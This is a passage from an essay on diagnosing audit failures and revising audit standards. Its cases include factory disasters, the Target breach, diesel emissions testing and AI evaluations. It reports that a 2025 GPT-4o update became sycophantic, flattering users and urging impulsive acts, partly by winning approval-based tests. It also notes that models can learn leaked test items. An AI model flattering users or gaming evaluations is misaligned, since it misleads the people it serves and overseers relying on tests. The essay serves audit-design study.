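| 1. Were the failed system and its use in scope? | Audit contract, scope statement, log of which version handled the case | Incomplete criteria if the standard let the auditor leave them out; a missed finding if it did not; stale evidence if the use began later |
| 2. Did the fault exist on the audit date? | Archived version with its settings, change log | Stale evidence if it did not |
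| 3. Did any criterion, read literally, require a test that would reveal it? | The standard as worded on the audit date | Incomplete criteria if none did |
| 4. Would re-performance find it? | Working papers, samples, raw results | A missed finding, and whether the auditor or the prescribed test was to blame |
| 5. Did someone find it and then ignore it? | Draft reports, emails, minutes, list of promised fixes | Inaction |
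| 6. Was the failure within a rate that the audit had accepted? | Written error limit, number of cases since the audit | Chance |

The investigator should answer all six questions, even if the first one seems to explain everything, because a failure can have several causes. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer when the records are missing.

Some records are much harder to get than others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes structural information such as policies, procedural information such as system documentation, operational information such as staff interviews and incident records, and technical information such as logs and code. Technical records allow better assurance but create a bigger security risk when the company shares them. Questions 2 and 4 depend most on these records, so they can go unanswered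 if the company refuses access.

Before re-running the archived version that passed the audit, the investigator should reproduce the fault in the version that failed. If the fault doesn't appear there, the test conditions are wrong, and a clean run of the archived version would mean nothing. The archived version also needs its original filters, instructions and tools. Many AI systems give different answers to the same input, so one run of each version isn't enough. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 runs is only 64%, and it takes 59 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

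If nobody kept the old version, the change log is the next best evidence. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behaviour to decay faster than assurance about governance, so old evidence about a chatbot's refusals is more likely to explain the failure than equally old evidence about who sits on the safety committee.

**Reading the criteria.** Reading the criteria literally means asking what the weakest compliant test would have been, as Jin and colleagues did with the DNA standard. The investigator must also use the wording in force at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that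 its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. An investigator who used the wrong version could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same model.

In re-performance, a second auditor repeats the audit with the same access as the first. The second auditor shouldn't know what went wrong, because anyone who has heard about a misfiled gas report will look for one.

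The housing association's auditor checked 40 gas and boiler reports. If the software misfiled 1% of such reports, a sample of 40 would contain no errors 67% of the time, so most careful auditors would have missed the fault too. If it misfiled 10%, the chance of seeing no errors would be only 1.5%, which suggests carelessness, and someone should find out how the auditor worked.

**Checking for chance.** Suppose the criterion had allowed the software to misfile 1% of gas reports, and the association receives 1,000 a year. The criterion would then have allowed about ten errors a year. With a true error rate of 1%, 12 or more errors would occur in about 30% of years, so 12 errors could easily be chance. Twenty or more would occur in only about 0.3% of years, so 20 errors would need another explanation.

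Chance is a fair diagnosis only if someone wrote down the 1% limit before the audit. Even then, tenants may object that the limit was far too lenient for gas leaks. If they are right, the criteria are at fault for setting the wrong limit rather than for omitting a test.

### A factory fire, a collapsed building and stolen card numbers

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. About three weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, after an inspection by a Pakistani subcontractor. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of arson.

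Arson caused the factory fire, but it doesn't explain why so many people couldn't get out. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, reconstructed the fire and concluded in 2018 that the building's design and management had increased the death toll. The fault to diagnose is therefore the lack of escape routes.

SA8000 required a safe and healthy workplace. The owners are very unlikely to have barred the windows in the three weeks after certification, so the inspectors should have been able to see at least that part of the fault. This makes the case mainly a missed finding. It is less certain that they could have seen the locked exits, since managers could have unlocked them for the visit. The standard's wording may also have contributed, because one auditor could check for a "safe" workplace by counting fire extinguishers and another by timing an evacuation.

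Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed on April 24, 2013, and killed more than 1,100 people. Bureau Veritas, working for the Canadian retailer Loblaw, was one of the firms that had audited garment factories in the building. Victims and their families sued both companies in Canada, and the Ontario courts dismissed the claims in *Das v. George Weston Limited*. The audits in that case covered working conditions but not the building's structure.

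A second auditor with the same instructions could have done perfect work and still passed the factories, so the main diagnosis is incomplete criteria. But another firm, TÜV Rheinland, had audited a different factory in the building, and its report described the construction quality as good, according to a complaint by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights and other groups. If so, the diagnosis is more complicated, because the auditor offered reassurance about something the criteria had not required anyone to test.

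Factory managers also failed to act on a warning. Large cracks appeared the day before the collapse, and an engineer said the building was unsafe. A bank branch in the building closed, but the managers ordered their workers back the next morning. The auditors had no part in that decision, which probably caused more deaths than anything in their reports.

The breach at Target, a US retailer, is harder to classify. Between November 27 and December 15, 2013, thieves copied about 40 million card numbers from its tills. Target's chief executive said that the company had received its certificate in September 2013 under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard.

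Inaction is the best-documented cause. Staff of a US Senate committee reported in 2014 that Target seemed not to have responded to several automatic warnings about the attackers' software. The attackers had got in with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor.

The state of the network in September is less clear. Verizon's security consultants began testing it on December 21, and the journalist Brian Krebs later obtained their confidential report. The consultants had cracked 86% of about 547,000 passwords and reached tills in one store through a deli scale in another. So many weak passwords are unlikely to have appeared in three months, which suggests that the assessor missed them if they were on systems the assessor had to examine. But PCI DSS recommended, and did not require, separating the payment systems from the rest of the network, so the route through the deli scale may partly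 reflect incomplete criteria. Some settings could also have changed after September. Outsiders would need the assessor's working papers to judge how much each cause contributed.

### The diagnosis that each party prefers

The parties to these disputes usually favoured the explanation least damaging to them. KiK, the German retailer that was Ali Enterprises' main customer, emphasised the arson. TÜV Rheinland said checking Rana Plaza's structure was not part of its assignment. Target's chief executive mentioned the certificate in the same statement as the breach.

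Organisations behind a standard have the opposite interest from auditors, because they would be to blame for incomplete criteria. In 2009 Ellen Richey, then the head of risk at Visa, said that no company had yet turned out to be compliant with PCI DSS at the time of a breach. That could be true and still be weak evidence that the standard was adequate. PCI DSS contains hundreds of detailed requirements, and investigators who search a large company after a breach will probably find that it had neglected one of them. They also need to show that the lapse let the thieves in. Otherwise every breach will be blamed on the company, even if the criteria were at fault.

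Victims' lawyers have reason to look for a finding the auditor missed, because an auditor who broke a duty may have to pay damages. It is much harder to sue anyone for not running a test that no standard required.

A self-serving diagnosis can still be correct. TÜV Rheinland's point about its assignment suited the firm, but it was a good one. An investigator should still ask each party for records that could prove its explanation wrong, and should have no stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that an audited AI developer should get a structured opportunity to correct factual errors but must not unduly influence the conclusions.

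### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

AI companies' internal checks can fail in the same ways as audits. In one well-documented example, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning its responses were geared too much towards pleasing users. It flattered them, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

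OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Automatic tests covered areas such as maths, coding and personality. Safety tests looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Experts tried the model by hand, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. The automatic test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some experts felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

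The six questions give fairly clear answers:

1. The updated model was in scope, because OpenAI had tested that version.
2. The fault was already there. OpenAI traces it to changes in training, so stale evidence isn't the explanation.
3. No deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for its models explicitly discouraged the behaviour, but that did not create a test.
4. Repeating the same checks would probably have produced the same good results.
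5. Experts had noticed something, and the company overrode them.
6. OpenAI's account mentions no accepted rate of sycophancy, and the behaviour was too widespread to be a few unlucky answers.

The main cause was incomplete criteria. Inaction also contributed, but that word needs some care because the experts had not reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and in hindsight it is easy to read their doubts as a clear warning.

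The A/B test had another weakness, because it partly relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added a training signal based on the same kind of ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the test, and including more users would not have corrected that bias.

Real use exposed the problem quickly. OpenAI watched early reactions for two days, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, which would address the incomplete criteria. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the other figures looked good, which would address the inaction.

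OpenAI also admitted in May that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release checks. In October 2025, it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide to its standard safety tests for new models, both of which a test for flattery alone could have missed.

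All this evidence comes from OpenAI. The company was unusually frank about its mistakes, but it chose which ones to describe, and nobody outside the company has published results from rerunning its checks.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports that assess whether its Claude models could cause a catastrophe. These are also self-assessments, but outsiders have reviewed parts of them.

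The February 2026 report came out while one of Anthropic's safeguards was switched off. According to The Next Web, filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so investigators had to use the raw transcripts.

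They used a Claude model to search them, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. So a safeguard failed after a reassuring report, but no harm is known to have followed.

The fault existed in February, which rules out stale evidence. Anthropic later wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so the platforms were outside its scope. Because Anthropic itself had chosen which parts to examine, the diagnosis is incomplete criteria. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

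METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found other problems in the same report when it reviewed the section on whether AI could automate research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of a model and counted one missing answer as a negative one. A recount could have caught this, so it resembles a missed finding. Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully, which resembles incomplete criteria. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. An inadequate assessment can still reach a correct conclusion, so an investigator who looks only at failures will miss some inadequate assessments.

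In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thinks it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the threshold in Anthropic's July policy. Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

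- The company observes or expects that its models' abilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to inputs such as more computing power.

Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, and had not seen the unredacted assessment.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

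Incomplete criteria is a poor fit, because the models and the threshold were both in scope and a criterion existed. METR wrote "at the time", so stale evidence was not its main complaint. That leaves a missed finding, but only a possible one, because METR wrote "plausible" and did not conclude that the models had crossed the threshold. The reporting was also at fault, because Anthropic had noticed the doubt but gave the public a firmer answer. None of the five diagnoses quite covers that reporting fault. "Inaction" is the closest, but it would wrongly suggest that Anthropic knew its models had crossed the threshold.

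Anthropic has a reasonable defence, since its best estimate was below two and reporting every plausible alternative would make a report unreadable. But when an estimate is this close to the threshold, readers need to know how close, because nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. For its later assessment, METR estimated from benchmark scores that progress after October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Brinsa.

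Later evidence doesn't settle what was true in July. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress describes October, and the pace could have changed in three months. In a securities filing that Cotra quotes, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but that doesn't show whether it had already met it on July 15.

Outsiders can't yet repeat the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic says the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and one solution is to give a second evaluator the same confidential access. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company,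 had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not used it.

### A tally of 20 failures

An organisation that diagnoses many failures can count how many had each main cause. In this invented example, a regulator investigates 20 failures of repair-sorting software, all of which followed clean audits. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of failures with each main cause, treating the 20 as a random sample.

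| Diagnosis | Main cause | Contributed at all | Range for main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete criteria | 8 | 11 | 22% to 61% |
| Missed finding | 4 | 6 | 8% to 42% |
| Stale evidence | 3 | 5 | 5% to 36% |
| Inaction | 2 | 8 | 3% to 30% |
| Chance | 1 | 1 | 1% to 24% |
| Unknown | 2 | – | 3% to 30% |

Incomplete criteria rank first among the causes, but the ranges overlap so much that another 20 failures could easily produce a different order. Inaction was the main cause of only two failures but contributed to eight, so a regulator who recorded a single cause for each failure would badly underestimate its role.

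The 20 failures are probably not a random sample either, because of reporting bias. If people report gas failures to the regulator more often than mould failures, the tally understates how often incomplete criteria lead to harm.

A tally also lacks denominators. Suppose one firm audited 1,400 systems and 14 later failed, while another audited 200 and six later failed. The second firm has fewer failures in the tally but a higher failure rate, 3% compared with 1%.

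The same problem affects the four missed findings. Auditors missed 4% of the faults that the criteria covered if they caught 96 others, but half if they caught only four. The tally of missed findings is four in both cases, so the regulator should also collect records of the faults that auditors found in time, including those in audits that ended in a failure.

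## Revise the standard to close the gaps

When investigations keep ending in "incomplete criteria", the standard's owner has to change the standard, because retraining the auditors won't help. The change can go wrong at every step, from the first complaint to the date the revised standard takes effect.

### What should start a revision

One serious incident is enough to open a revision if the investigation finds that no criterion required a test for the harm. A second child falling ill from mould would add little information. For lesser harms, the owner can set a threshold in advance, such as three diagnoses of the same missing test in a year.

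A new clause is most useful when several failures call for the same test. In the invented tally of 20 failures, incomplete criteria were the main cause of eight. If six of those eight involved mould, one new clause could have prevented most of them. If they involved eight different harms, adding a clause for each would address each harm only after it had occurred, and the standard's owner should go back to the list of harms instead.

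The standard should be revised when a new capability appears, before anyone gets hurt. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Until then, people had assumed that models which only produce text could not act as agents, so no internal audit had tested for it. Manheim and colleagues also want developers to predict a model's abilities before training it, so that evaluators can check whether the finished model exceeds the predictions. Exceeding them by a wide margin would be a good reason to revise the standard, because it can be detected without anyone reporting a harm.

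### Who proposes and who decides

Anyone should be able to propose a change, even if they can't draft one. The consultation on the DNA software standard required every comment to include a solution, which allowed the board to set aside a warning that later proved right. A tenant may know that the landlord ignores mould but can't be expected to write an audit clause. The proposal form should therefore require only the harm and the evidence, and staff working for the standard's owner should do the drafting. The owner should also answer every proposal publicly within a fixed time and give reasons for any refusal.

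Opening up the decisions to outsiders is harder, because the people who know the systems best often work for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues want the board of an oversight body to have significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Jin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the DNA case. Laboratories may want to save resources, while biologists may ask for larger and more varied samples and defence lawyers for fuller records, so a standard set by laboratories alone will favour flexibility.

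### Draft the clause and pilot it

Jin and colleagues recommend that a requirement name who must act, the least they must do, and any earlier step on which the rest depends. They also want expectations that a result could contradict. A clause on mould could read:

> The auditor shall collect 300 reports about mould, in tenants' own words, that a housing inspector has judged urgent without seeing the software's decision. At least 100 shall describe the problem without using the word "mould". The auditor shall run all 300 through the version of the software in use and publish how many it files as routine. The software fails if that number is above six.

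The owner should then test the draft clause on systems whose history is known. In this invented pilot, the auditor applies it to archived versions of eight systems that later misfiled mould reports, and to 40 systems where inspections of flats found no such problem. Seven of the eight bad systems fail the clause, but so do four of the 40 sound ones.

In an ordinary market, where few systems have the fault, most of the systems that fail the clause will be sound. If 5% of 1,000 systems are faulty, about 44 of the 50 faulty systems will fail, along with 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 32% of the systems that fail will have the fault. Retesting every failed system on a fresh set of reports would raise that to about 80%, if errors in the two tests are independent, but the audits would then catch 38 faulty systems instead of 44.

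With only eight failures, the true catch rate could also be anywhere from 47% to almost 100%, and if the drafters had all eight cases in front of them, the result overstates how well the clause works. They could instead draft the clause from half of the cases and test it on the other half. Two auditors should also apply the clause separately to the same evidence, since a clause they disagree on needs rewording even if it catches every past failure.

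### Set a start date and remove dead criteria

The standard's owner should announce the start date together with the new clause. Applying the clause to new systems first gives suppliers time to fix old ones, but certificates issued under the old version must also expire by a set date. Otherwise a supplier can avoid the new test for years by never describing a system as new.

The people revising the standard should also look for criteria to remove. A criterion is a candidate if systems that fail it later cause no more harm than systems that pass. Suppose that 6 of 50 systems that failed a criterion later hurt someone, and 54 of 450 that passed it did too. Both rates are 12%, so failing the criterion doesn't seem to predict harm.

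There are two reasons to hesitate. With only 50 systems, the true rate among those that failed could be from about 5% to 24%. And if their suppliers fixed the fault before the systems went live, even a useful criterion would produce equal rates. The owner could instead suspend the criterion for a random half of audits for a year and check whether the fault is more common in that half.

This method suits minor harms. Suspending the rule on gas leaks to see what happens would be too dangerous, and auditors can't use incident records to justify a criterion on biological weapons, because the criterion is meant to prevent even one incident. For severe harms like these, experts have to judge whether the test still separates safe systems from unsafe ones.

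### Europe's road test for cars

Europe has completed this kind of revision for its car exhaust standards. New models used to go on sale after passing a laboratory test. The EU repeatedly lowered its limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute city air, eventually to 80 milligrams per kilometre for diesel cars. But for a long time, newer diesel cars emitted more NOx even as the limits tightened, according to TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025).

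In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted 11 million cars worldwide with software to cheat emissions tests. British, French and German authorities then tested 134 diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road. *Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail to capture the NOX emissions of diesel cars in Europe?* summarises the results. Apart from a few cases slightly over the limit, the cars passed the official laboratory test. When they were driven on the road in the same speed pattern as in that test, cars built to the Euro 5 standard averaged 809 mg/km of NOX, 4.5 times their limit, and the newer Euro 6 cars averaged 377 mg/km, 4.7 times theirs.

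The average temperature was 10°C, which is ordinary weather in much of Europe, although manufacturers blamed the cold. 16% of the Euro 6 cars stayed under 80 mg/km on the road, so the limit was achievable.

The fault was partly in the criteria, because the laboratory test did not represent real driving. But software that detects a test and changes the engine's behaviour was already illegal, so failing to find it looks more like a missed finding. The problem went well beyond Volkswagen. ICCT, a research organisation on clean transport, reviewed about 1,400 government tests of diesels that predated the road test. It found that 85% of the tests on Euro 5 cars exceeded its own threshold for a likely illegal device, though exceeding that threshold isn't proof.

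The European Commission was already preparing a replacement. In 2007, its scientists had begun studying portable equipment for measuring exhaust on the road, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023). From September 2017, new models had to pass a road test as well as a better laboratory test. The limit stayed at 80 mg/km, but the road test at first allowed 2.1 times that, or 168 mg/km, partly because the equipment was imprecise. The multiplier fell to 1.43 and then, in September 2023, to 1.1, or 88 mg/km. Even 168 mg/km was less than half of what the average Euro 6 diesel had emitted in the earlier road tests.

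The Joint Research Centre has since tested about 90 cars approved under the new rules, and all of them met the road limits. The Centre is the Commission's own research service and helped to develop the test, so outside evidence is useful here. Yang, Rushton and Tate, in *Detected or not*, analysed 359,502 roadside measurements of passing cars from 2021 to 2023. NOx from the newest diesels in good working order was so low that the instruments could barely detect it. (They report the most typical value for each group of cars, which says little about the few that are broken.)

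Early and late Euro 6 cars had the same 80 mg/km limit, so comparing them is especially useful for judging the effect of the test. Lowering the limit had done little to cut emissions for years, but they fell sharply after the test changed. Although technology was improving too, TU Dresden also credits the road test and calls the change "both overdue and very successful".

| Measure | Before the new tests | After |
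|---|---|---|
| Diesel NOx on the road | 377 mg/km for Euro 6, 4.7 times the limit | All of about 90 petrol and diesel cars within the road limit |
| Median diesel NOx in hard driving | 617 mg/km | 318 mg/km |
| Real CO₂ above the official figure, without plug-in hybrids | 37% in 2016 | 8% in 2018, 14% in 2022 |
| Real CO₂ above the official figure, plug-in hybrids | – | 265% in 2021, 401% in 2023 |

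The second row shows that the new test has gaps too. It comes from *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions of the real-driving emissions test*, which measured emissions from cars driven harder than in the road test. It covered only seven older diesels and three newer ones. The newer cars emitted about half as much as the older ones, but their median was still far above the 168 mg/km the road test allowed.

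The CO₂ rows show the risk of revising a test only halfway. The EU replaced the old laboratory test with a better one, but the official CO₂ figures still come from the laboratory. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* that the gap between official and real-world emissions narrowed sharply and then began to grow again. The growth is less certain than the initial drop, since their newest analysis of drivers' own records puts the gap at 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023. Plug-in hybrids are the clearest failure. In 2023 they emitted about five times their official value, mainly because the test greatly overstates how much people drive them on electricity.

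The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that real CO₂ emissions from cars with combustion engines had not dropped. It also said that manufacturers had exploited loopholes in the test requirements during the 2010s (Van Overstraeten, 2024, *EU Auditors Say Real CO2 Emissions From Most Cars Have Not Fallen*).

People know about the new gap because the EU has required fuel meters in new cars since 2021, which let Díaz and colleagues use data from about 8 million cars. The Commission must use these data to assess whether it could adjust manufacturers' results if the gap grows. An AI standard could copy this by requiring companies to record the outcomes the audit is meant to predict. The housing association, for example, would log how long each mould report waited and what the inspector found.

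The road test's timeline is harder to copy for AI audits. The test took ten years to go from the first studies to the first compulsory use, including two after the scandal. Manheim and colleagues argue that an audit standard suited to ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023.

### Five routes for AI

**A standards board.** Manheim and colleagues think publishing more one-off AI audit standards does harm, because the standards multiply, contradict each other and go out of date. They want a permanent board that keeps revising the standards. When a new question came up between editions, the board would issue guidance, as the body that sets US accounting rules does. Working groups would handle particular uses, since software that designs dental implants needs stricter criteria than software that designs objects for a game.

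The paper argues mainly by analogy with aviation, nuclear power, medicines and accounting, and doesn't measure whether such boards reduce harm. It is also unclear about who would sit on the board. The paper says people harmed by AI must have a voice, but its conclusion describes "people actively building auditing systems and performing audits", with cooperation from regulators and industry.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit to oversee auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which the US created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards subject to government approval, inspect audits, investigate failures, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could also order an audit to be redone to find out whether a failure came from a careless auditor or a poor criterion, which a board that only writes standards cannot do. Creating the body would require a law, which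 Brundage and colleagues expect to take time. Once established, it could inspect the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

California's SB 813 relies on working groups, and its AB 1405 relies on a registry of AI auditors. A registry helps customers see who offers audits and could also be used to collect complaints about auditors, but it doesn't add harms to anyone's audit criteria. The working groups could add them, though their value will depend on who is on them and whether anyone has to act on their recommendations. They would also benefit from the safety incident reports that developers already send to the state under SB 53, if the state shares them.

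European standards bodies write **EU harmonised standards** at the Commission's request. Under the AI Act, a company that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write *common specifications* itself, so a deadlocked committee can't block the criteria for ever. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025, with the standards unfinished, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

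**AIUC-1** is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which links certification to insurance. Its quarterly retests are likely to produce new evidence far more often than any of the public routes. An insurer that pays for failures also has a financial reason to drop criteria that don't predict failures, but it learns mostly about the losses its policies cover. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work at the company, expect insurance to help mainly with the everyday risks of using AI, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

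| Route | Speed | Independence | Incident data | Voice of affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards board | Fast, if it can issue guidance between editions | Depends on members and funding | No power to demand it | Promised, without guaranteed seats |
| Body overseeing auditors | Slow to create, then fairly fast | Strongest design | Good, through inspections and investigations | Outsiders on the board, though not necessarily those at risk |
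| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Moderate | Depends on who joins the groups | Possible, through SB 53 reports | Depends on who joins the groups |
| EU standards | Slow, with a fallback | Company experts do much of the drafting, but the Commission can step in | Authorities receive reports of serious incidents | Formal but weak |
| AIUC-1 | Fastest | Commercial | Insurance claims only | Weak |

The oversight body has the best chance of learning from failures, because it would see both the audit files and the incidents. Until a legislature creates that body, an insurer's standard can improve quickly on harms that lead to claims. No route does well in the last column, but any of them could improve by reserving seats for people at risk and paying them for their time, as companies pay their own experts.

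### Capture, gaming, vagueness and cost

Companies will try to shape the criteria to suit themselves. Manheim and colleagues expect this by default, and regard some industry-led schemes for "responsible AI" as attempts to head off regulation. They concede that a board wouldn't solve the problem, though working in the open would make it easier to see. Excluding companies would be a mistake, since they know how their systems fail. A workable compromise is to let them submit evidence and comment on drafts, publish everything they submit, and give most of the votes to people with no stake in passing the audit.

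Capture can also happen without lobbying. Jin and colleagues warn that designers often fit a standard to its users' current habits so that people will adopt it. If every existing audit complies on the first day, the owner should ask whether the new standard closes any gaps.

Companies may game any fixed measure, as the diesel scandal shows. Even honest companies tend to move towards a limit. Manheim and colleagues point out that if meeting a limit on bias costs money, a company has a reason to get as close to the limit as it can without exceeding it. An AI model can also learn the test if the questions, or similar ones, end up in its training data.

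Auditors can make this harder by keeping their questions secret and replacing them regularly. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to look at, keep or train on the test material without consent. They also suggest planting marked data in it, so that auditors can later detect whether a model was trained on it. Moving the measurement closer to the harm, as the road test does, also helps. A manufacturer can still tune a car for the conditions of that test, as the results in hard driving suggest, but the easiest way to pass is now to clean the exhaust in most ordinary driving.

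Broad criteria, such as "the system must not endanger tenants", are one proposed way to prevent gaming, but they let two auditors reach opposite conclusions, and the company can hire the more generous one. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards turn into box-ticking and that flexible ones invite companies to shop for opinions, so they would keep the goals general and durable and let the tests change. Manheim and colleagues also prefer principles, but accept that minimum rules have to go with them. In practice, the standard can state the broad goal and require the company to write down, before testing, a specific result that would count as failure. The auditor then checks whether that result occurred, and outsiders can judge whether the company set a serious criterion for failure.

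With a fixed budget, a longer list of criteria leaves the auditor less time to check each one. Suppose a revision raises coverage from 60% to 80% of serious problems, but the share of covered problems the auditor detects falls from 80% to 60%. The audit still exposes 48% of serious problems, before allowing for stale evidence.

Auditors can shorten an audit by selecting some criteria at random. If a standard has 30 criteria, ten of them for severe harms, the auditor could test those ten every year and draw five of the other 20 by lot after the company has finished its preparations. The audit would be half as long as a full one, but a company that neglected four of the 20 would still have a 72% chance of being tested on at least one of them. The report must list the criteria tested that year, or readers will assume the auditor tested all 30.

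### Fixed criteria and open-ended investigation

Even revised criteria can only describe harms that somebody has thought of. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep some freedom to change the scope as they learn more, and to carry out loosely structured *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system in any way they like. Red-teaming finds new kinds of failure, but it is a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company may get a worse result only because its testers were more inventive.

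The two kinds of work should therefore have separate time set aside and separate sections in the report. An auditor might spend 80% of the time on the fixed criteria, which decide whether the system passes, and 20% on whatever looks worrying. If the housing association's auditor reads old requests and finds that the software files "black spots above the cot" as routine, the report should describe this even though no criterion mentions mould. The auditor should also send the finding to the standard's owner as a proposed change. If auditors at other landlords find the same thing, the owner has reason to revise the standard before an investigator has to diagnose a failure.

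If an auditor finds a serious fault that the criteria don't cover, the auditor can report that the system met the criteria and state the fault beside the result. The insurer can then decide what to do. Failing the system on a new ground could be unfair to the company, which met every criterion it knew about, and would make the pass mark unpredictable. But it would be worse for the tenants if the system passed without any mention of the fault.

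Companies will often fix such faults before the report comes out. Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors should report them anyway, because otherwise no one else learns about the weakness or how to fix it. The repaired faults are also some of the best evidence the standard's owner has about which tests are worth keeping.

### State the exclusions until the revision arrives

A revision can take years, and in the meantime auditors will go on using criteria with known gaps. They can at least disclose those gaps. Brundage and colleagues want each report to list the risks it left out and why, for instance because the auditor lacked resources or the company denied access.

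Current reports are uneven in giving readers the context they need. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside evaluators, and scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of context.

| What the reports covered | Reports out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
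| Auditors' expertise | 12 |
| Access and resources the auditors had | 7 |
| How the auditors were chosen, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 |
| When the findings stop being valid | 0 |

Ten of the 18 reports discussed their limitations only minimally, so the first row is less reassuring than it looks. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could get full marks for that item.

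The rules give auditors little reason to do better. Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks, and found that only eight called for disclosures about the integrity of the audit process and only two about access and resources. They propose a standard "audit card" that covers who did the audit, what they tested and how, what access they had, who paid them, who reviewed the work and what would make the findings obsolete. They admit that filling one in takes time, which auditors are often short of.

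For the housing association, the most important lines would fit under the result on the first page:

> This audit did not test how the software handles reports of mould, although the association's list of harms includes serious illness from mould. This result expires when the supplier next updates the software or on June 30, whichever comes first.

The second sentence matters because a list of exclusions alone doesn't show readers which ones are important. If a report listed 40 of them, readers could miss mould between cosmetic damage and late replies.

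It isn't known whether such statements change what readers believe, and Staufer and colleagues did not test this. Two of the ten experts they interviewed said that policymakers have little time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level, which gives some reason for doubt. The British experiment is also discouraging, because a fuller financial audit report raised readers' expectations. But that report explained more about the audit in general, and a blunt sentence about one missing test might work differently.

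A small experiment could test whether the three lines above help readers understand what the audit covered. Researchers would show some readers the association's report with the lines and others the same report without them, then ask both groups whether the audit had checked for mould. If half of the readers wrongly say yes without the lines, about 93 readers for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. The researchers should also ask whether readers would rent a flat there, because people can remember an exclusion correctly and still ignore it when they decide.
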